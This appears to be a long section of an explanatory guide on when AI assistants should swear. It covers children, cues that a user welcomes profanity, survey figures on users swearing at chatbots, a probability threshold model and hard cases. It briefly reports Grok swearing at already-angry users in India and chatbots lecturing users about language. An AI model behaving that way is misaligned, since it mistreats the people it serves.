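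Surveying people directly about assistants would be a better guide than any of these comparisons. Researchers should show respondents whole replies, with and without a swear word, in each of the six settings, and tell them whether the user had sworn first. They should also ask what respondents would do about a reply they disliked, since ignoring it is very different from cancelling a subscription.

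### Children and teenagers

Eight in 10 UK children use AI chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults, and both groups turn to them for companionship (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). Protecting children was also a central concern when British audiences judged offensive language in broadcasting.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. In its summary, OpenAI says the assistant should engage with teenagers respectfully and "meet teens where they are", while refusing things like sexualised or violent roleplay and help with hiding harm. Neither this summary nor the notes on the August 2026 update, which dealt with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, mentions swearing, though a short summary wouldn't necessarily list every rule.

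The August update may still matter for swearing, because people often treat shared swearing as a sign of closeness. An assistant that swears like a 14-year-old's friends could encourage the attachment that rules about relationships are meant to limit. Meeting teenagers where they are is a reason not to scold them for swearing. If a 15-year-old writes "my maths teacher is such a dick", the assistant can ask what happened without objecting to the word or repeating it.

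Younger children also need their own standard. Jay and Janschewitz report that children are more sensitive than adults to words such as "fart", "dork" and "wimp", which most adults find inoffensive. A product for seven-year-olds that blocks only the words adults find strong would let through some that bother its users.

The difficult case is a general assistant that doesn't know the user's age. Suppose a developer estimates ages and is right about 98% of the users it classes as adults. Out of ten million such accounts, 200,000 would still belong to children. Any of those children might see swearing if the assistant swore at its own discretion, whereas with a default of not swearing, it would mostly be those who asked for it.

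A child can type "you can swear" as easily as an adult can, so the request shows what the user wants but not their age or what their parents would allow. A developer could demand proof of age, but asking adults to upload a passport before the assistant says "shit" would be absurd and would create a privacy risk much worse than the swearing. It seems reasonable to honour a clear request unless the account or the conversation suggests that the user is a child. Someone who has just asked for help with Year 6 fractions should probably get a clean answer, even though they might be a parent.

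None of this justifies hiding the words from children who ask about them. One woman in the New Zealand survey said she hadn't wanted her daughter to pick up bad language from television, especially when she wasn't there to explain it. Unlike television, an assistant can tell a child who asks about a word heard at school what it means and why it might upset people. A teenager studying a novel also needs the assistant to quote it accurately.

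## Telling when swearing is welcome

An assistant that swears only for people who want it has to work out who those people are, mostly from what they type. A friend can watch someone's face after a first "shit" and adjust, but a user who dislikes an assistant's swear word may just close the window.

### Ranking the cues

Some cues are much better evidence than others. From strongest to weakest:

| Cue | Example | What it supports |
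|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Swear as much as you like" | Swearing in the assistant's own voice |
| Saved preference | A sweary tone chosen in the settings | The same, unless the conversation turns serious |
| Role or genre | A scene on a burning submarine | Swearing by the characters |
| Casual swearing | "this fucking printer" | A more casual tone |
| Angry swearing | "wrong AGAIN, you useless piece of shit" | Fixing the mistake |

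A direct request should outweigh the other cues because the user has said what they want, while the other cues only help the assistant guess. If a user writes formally but asks for swearing, the assistant should swear. It should also keep its replies clean for a user who has asked for that, even if the user swears in every message.

A saved preference carries the same information, but it is older. A user who chose it in March while planning a stag weekend may be asking about a biopsy in November. Its source also matters. Picking a tone from a menu is close to making a request, whereas a stored note that the user "likes crude humour" may be the assistant's own guess after one rowdy evening, which is less reliable.

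The role and genre a user asks for are strong cues about whether swearing is welcome in the piece itself, but weak cues about the rest of the assistant's reply. A user who asks for a submarine scene expects the crew to swear, but hasn't said whether the assistant should swear when introducing it.

A user who swears casually doesn't mind typing swear words, but may not want to read them from a machine. The user's swearing is still a good reason for the assistant to be less formal in other ways.

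Angry swearing at the assistant is the weakest cue that swearing is welcome, even though it often contains the most taboo words. A system that only counted taboo words would swear most at people who were already furious, which is roughly what Grok did in India.

### How often people swear at chatbots

Swearing at chatbots is common. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes a report by the analytics company Searchable, which found that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. Technology outlets reported the figure in November. Cawley (2026) covered it for TechRadar in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, and the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal took it from TechRadar. All of these articles rely on Searchable's research, so they are not independent evidence.

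People seem to swear to chatbots about as much as they swear to each other. Searchable analysed 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026 and found 19.1 swear words and slurs per 10,000 words, or about one in 520, according to 24 Kanal's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) ("A huge number of people insult AI"). That rate is a little above Love's for British conversation in the mid-2010s and well below Jay's estimate. The comparison is rough because the word lists differ, and the users who volunteered their messages may not talk to chatbots as everyone else does.

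A word count can't distinguish "you're shit at this" from "this printer is shit", so the 33% may include some people who swore happily alongside the assistant and never attacked it.

Other surveys give very different figures. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most people in a Tidio survey had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and that users were often rude and polite in the same conversation. Heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that only 6% of 1,005 people surveyed by the German industry association Bitkom said they had insulted a chatbot. Insulting is narrower than swearing, and people may forget what they typed or prefer not to admit it. The reported share depends heavily on the question, and "about a third" is best treated as a rough figure for one country.

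What came just before the hostile messages matters more for an assistant. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* ("Nearly a third of US users curse AI bots; new Anthropic rules curb malicious behaviour"), reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Someone who swears after asking twice for British spelling and getting "color" again is not inviting the assistant to relax its language. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused a request or lectured the user. That share is small, but lecturing users about their language could easily increase it.

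The report also compared complaints with and without swearing. By the end of the conversation, 31% of complaints with swearing had led to a fix, compared with 41% of calm corrections. The problem definitely remained in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones. 葉 says that 24% of problems were solved with insults and 35% without, but those look like the unsolved figures swapped. 24 Kanal's version is more likely to be right because it quotes two of Searchable's managers.

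People probably swear at chatbots more when a problem is hard or has already gone wrong repeatedly, and those problems are less likely to end well whatever anyone types. So even if conversations with swearing end badly more often, the swearing may not be the cause. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a study in which ruder prompts generally got more accurate answers. Either way, an assistant should put as much effort into responding to an angry correction as to a calm one.

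Swearing at a chatbot isn't usually against the rules either. Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to "extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly". One "for fuck's sake" about a spreadsheet falls far short of that, so NEWStalk 870 overstates the policy when it tells readers that Anthropic is warning people not to swear at its chatbot.

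Users disagree about how a chatbot should respond when they swear. Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, surveyed 645 people and measured two features of their moral outlook. Idealists, who think that doing the right thing needn't harm anyone, liked chatbots that actively intervened, while relativists, who doubt that moral rules apply everywhere, liked chatbots that only reacted. Ignoring the swearing therefore won't please everybody, but an assistant can't tell a user's moral outlook from a swear word, and most people who swear at a chatbot have a complaint it could address instead.

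Park and colleagues also found that people who saw a chatbot as more human-like were more likely to use offensive words about disliked acquaintances, ethnic groups and political parties. If swearing makes an assistant seem more human, some users may start talking to it as they would to a mate in the pub. That is speculative, but it is a reason to distinguish swearing from slurs. The assistant can let a user's "fuck" pass without comment, but it needn't play along with a slur.

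### Putting numbers on the guess

Suppose that a swear word brings a benefit *b* if the user welcomes it and a cost *c* if they don't, and that *p* is the chance that they would welcome it. Swearing is worth it on average only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 9, one unwelcome swear word undoes the good of nine welcome ones. The threshold is then 9/10, so the assistant should swear only if it is more than 90% sure that the word is welcome.

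Suppose that 20 of 100 users would welcome swearing from an assistant, and that 60% of those 20 swear casually themselves, compared with 10% of the other 80. That makes 12 casual swearers who would welcome it and eight who wouldn't. When a user swears casually, the chance that they would welcome it therefore rises from 20% to 60%, but an assistant that swore back would still be wrong about two in five of these users.

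A second cue, such as the user typing "yooooo", might also be six times as likely from people who would like some swearing. If the two cues are independent, the chance that the user is one of those people rises to 90%. This only just reaches the threshold, where the assistant does equally well on average whether it swears or not.

Using a milder word requires less certainty that swearing is welcome. If the harm from an unwelcome "damn" is only 2, the threshold falls to 67%. Casual swearing alone still falls short, at 60%, but two independent cues are more than enough.

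A direct request is much stronger evidence that a user would welcome swearing. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 users would welcome it, and that 200 of them ask for it. Of the other 8,000, perhaps eight ask anyway, as a dare or to get a funny screenshot. Then 200 of the 208 users who ask would welcome swearing, or about 96%. Angry swearing may not be evidence at all. If a wrong answer makes both groups swear equally often, the chance that a user who swears at one would welcome swearing back stays at 20%.

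| Situation | Chance of welcome | Threshold for "fuck" (*c* = 9) | Threshold for "damn" (*c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, or angry swearing | 20% | 90% | 67% |
| Casual swearing | 60% | 90% | 67% |
| Casual swearing, starting from 40% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Two cues that overlap | 75% | 90% | 67% |
| Two independent cues | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Direct request | 96% | 90% | 67% |

The harm done by an unwelcome swear word, *c*, affects the result more than anything else. After one casual swear word, the assistant should say "fuck" only if an unwelcome one does less than one and a half times as much harm as a welcome one does good. Someone who thinks a misplaced swear word is a trivial annoyance will set *c* low and want the assistant to use its own judgement. Someone thinking about the customer who cancels, or the child at the next desk, will set it much higher and prefer a clean default.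 Much of their disagreement is about the size of *c*.

The threshold also depends on the benefit of swearing, which should include only what the swear word adds to a friendly reply without one. If that benefit is a tenth of what is assumed here, the threshold for "fuck" rises to 99%.

The starting chance of 20% is also a guess, and it should vary with the product. A small increase would change the answer for "damn", because casual swearing raises a starting chance of 25% to the 67% threshold. A comedy-writing tool could easily start above 25%, while a bank's assistant would start far lower.

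The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the cues are independent. People who type "yooooo" are often the same people who swear casually, so once the assistant has seen one cue, the other adds less evidence. In the table's example of overlapping cues, the second cue is only twice as common among people who would welcome swearing as among others, which leaves the chance that swearing is welcome at 75%. Three or four signs of a relaxed typist can feel like overwhelming evidence when they all reflect the same trait.

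This arithmetic is more useful to a developer than to an assistant in the middle of a conversation. The developer could replace the guesses by asking a sample of users whether they would have liked a swear word in a reply they had just received. Comparing the answers of users who had sworn with those of users who hadn't would show how well casual swearing predicts that a user would welcome it in replies.

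### Being informal without swearing

One casual "fuck" from a user may not be enough reason for an assistant to swear, but it is enough reason to drop a formal tone. Contractions help a lot. For example, "It's not your fault, the update broke it" sounds more like a person talking than "This issue is not a result of any action on your part."

Slang helps if it is the kind anyone might use, such as "dodgy", "a pain" or "knackered", and one or two casual words in a reply are enough. An assistant should be more careful with a dialect or the slang of a particular group, because speakers of African American English preferred suggestions in standard English to ones in their own dialect.

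Bluntness is probably the most underrated part of answering a user who swears. Many people who swear are in a hurry or fed up with being handled delicately, so they may prefer a short answer to a rude one. If a user asks, "is this contract as shit as it looks?", the assistant can reply, "Yes. Clause 9 lets them change the price whenever they want." That is about as direct as a friend would be, without swearing, and it is blunt about the contract, which is very different from being blunt about the person who nearly signed it.

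The assistant should also avoid friendly remarks about the user's language, such as "Ha, I like your style!", because they still draw attention to the swearing. But it should use the swearing as a clue to the problem. "The fucking margins have moved again" means that the margins matter most and that this isn't the first time. If the assistant moved them, it should apologize briefly and fix them, without a paragraph about how valid the anger is.

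This message from a user can show how much each register adds: "my flatmate put my favourite wool jumper in the dryer and now it'd fit a fucking hamster. can I save it?"

| Register | Reply |
|---|---|
| Formal | "I am sorry to hear that. It is often possible to restore some of the original size. Please soak the garment in lukewarm water with a little hair conditioner for 30 minutes, then stretch it gently and dry it flat." |
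| Casual and clean | "Oh no, poor jumper. You can often get some of the size back. Soak it in lukewarm water with a bit of hair conditioner for half an hour, then stretch it gently and dry it flat." |
| Mild swearing | "Damn, poor jumper. You can often get some of the size back. Soak it in lukewarm water with a bit of hair conditioner for half an hour, then stretch it gently and dry it flat." |
| Strong swearing | "Oh shit, poor fucking jumper. You can often get some of the size back. Soak it in lukewarm water with a bit of hair conditioner for half an hour, then stretch it gently and dry it flat." |

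All four replies give the same advice. The largest improvement comes from replacing the formal reply with the casual one, which takes the user's side and drops the phrase "the garment". Changing "Oh no" to "Damn" makes very little difference. The strong version could be the funniest of the four or the most embarrassing, depending on the reader.

The casual, clean reply is the best choice if the assistant has only this message to go on. The user swore about a jumper and wasn't angry with the assistant, but hasn't asked it to join in. The strong version would be fine if the user had started the conversation with "swear like my nan". Its swearing is all in the opening sentence, so the instructions stay easy to follow.

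### Hard cases

Permission to swear may no longer apply when someone's situation changes. Suppose a user asks on Monday for a foul-mouthed assistant, and on Thursday night writes that their brother is in intensive care. Monday's request was sincere, but an unwelcome "fuck" would now do far more harm. If it would do 50 times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the assistant should be at least 98% sure that swearing is welcome, and the 96% from Monday's request is no longer enough. The assistant should stop swearing but otherwise keep its manner, because a sudden change to formal sympathy could feel like being handed to someone else. If the user then says, "please just talk to me like you normally do", that is a new request, made knowing the bad news, and the assistant can follow it.

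Requests for insults also need careful reading. "Roast my dating profile" asks for jokes about the profile, and the assistant can make them merciless. "Be brutal about my novel" usually asks for honest criticism, so "the middle hundred pages drag" is more useful than "this is shit". But someone who has spent an hour describing how they failed their family, and then types "tell me I'm a worthless piece of shit", is serious. A direct request is the strongest cue on the list, but granting this one could hurt them badly. The assistant should plainly refuse to insult them and keep talking with them about what they described.

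Users also move from joking to formal work without announcing it. Someone might swap filthy limericks with an assistant for half an hour and then ask for a letter to their daughter's head teacher. The letter should be clean, and so should the sentence introducing it, even if the user has given general permission to swear, because the user could accidentally send "Right, here's the bloody letter" to the head teacher too. The assistant can swear again when the user goes back to limericks.

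If a developer has banned swearing, a user's request doesn't lift the ban, because a developer's instructions take priority over a user's. OpenAI's Model Spec says users may be unaware of these instructions, so an assistant that just ignores the request will look broken or prudish to a user who doesn't know about the ban. The assistant can instead tell the user that it can't swear: "I can't swear here, but I can tell you that this invoice is ridiculous."

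The ban may also cover more than it was meant to. For example, a housing charity might tell its assistant never to use profanity, and a tenant might then ask for help recording a neighbour's threats. An accurate record needs the neighbour's exact words. The charity almost certainly wanted to stop the assistant swearing at tenants, and would not want it to spoil their evidence. If the instruction explicitly covers quotations, the assistant has to follow it, but it can tell the tenant to fill in the exact words.

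When the assistant writes a message for the user to send, it knows even less about the recipient's tastes than about the user's. If a user wants a message that calls their friend Dave a lazy bastard for missing five-a-side, the assistant should write it, since the user knows Dave. It shouldn't add "fuck", because the user has judged that Dave will laugh at "bastard" but hasn't mentioned stronger words. For a message to a client or a landlord, it should write a clean draft unless the user asks for something else, even if the user swore throughout their explanation.

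This matters more when an assistant sends messages itself, because a user who gets a draft can take out a word that Dave's mother might see. OpenAI notes that a model working inside another company's software can't determine how its output relates to what the user sees, so it may be unable to tell whether anyone will check the text before it goes out. In that case, the assistant should use only swear words the user supplied for the message, and ask first if it isn't clear that they were meant for Dave.
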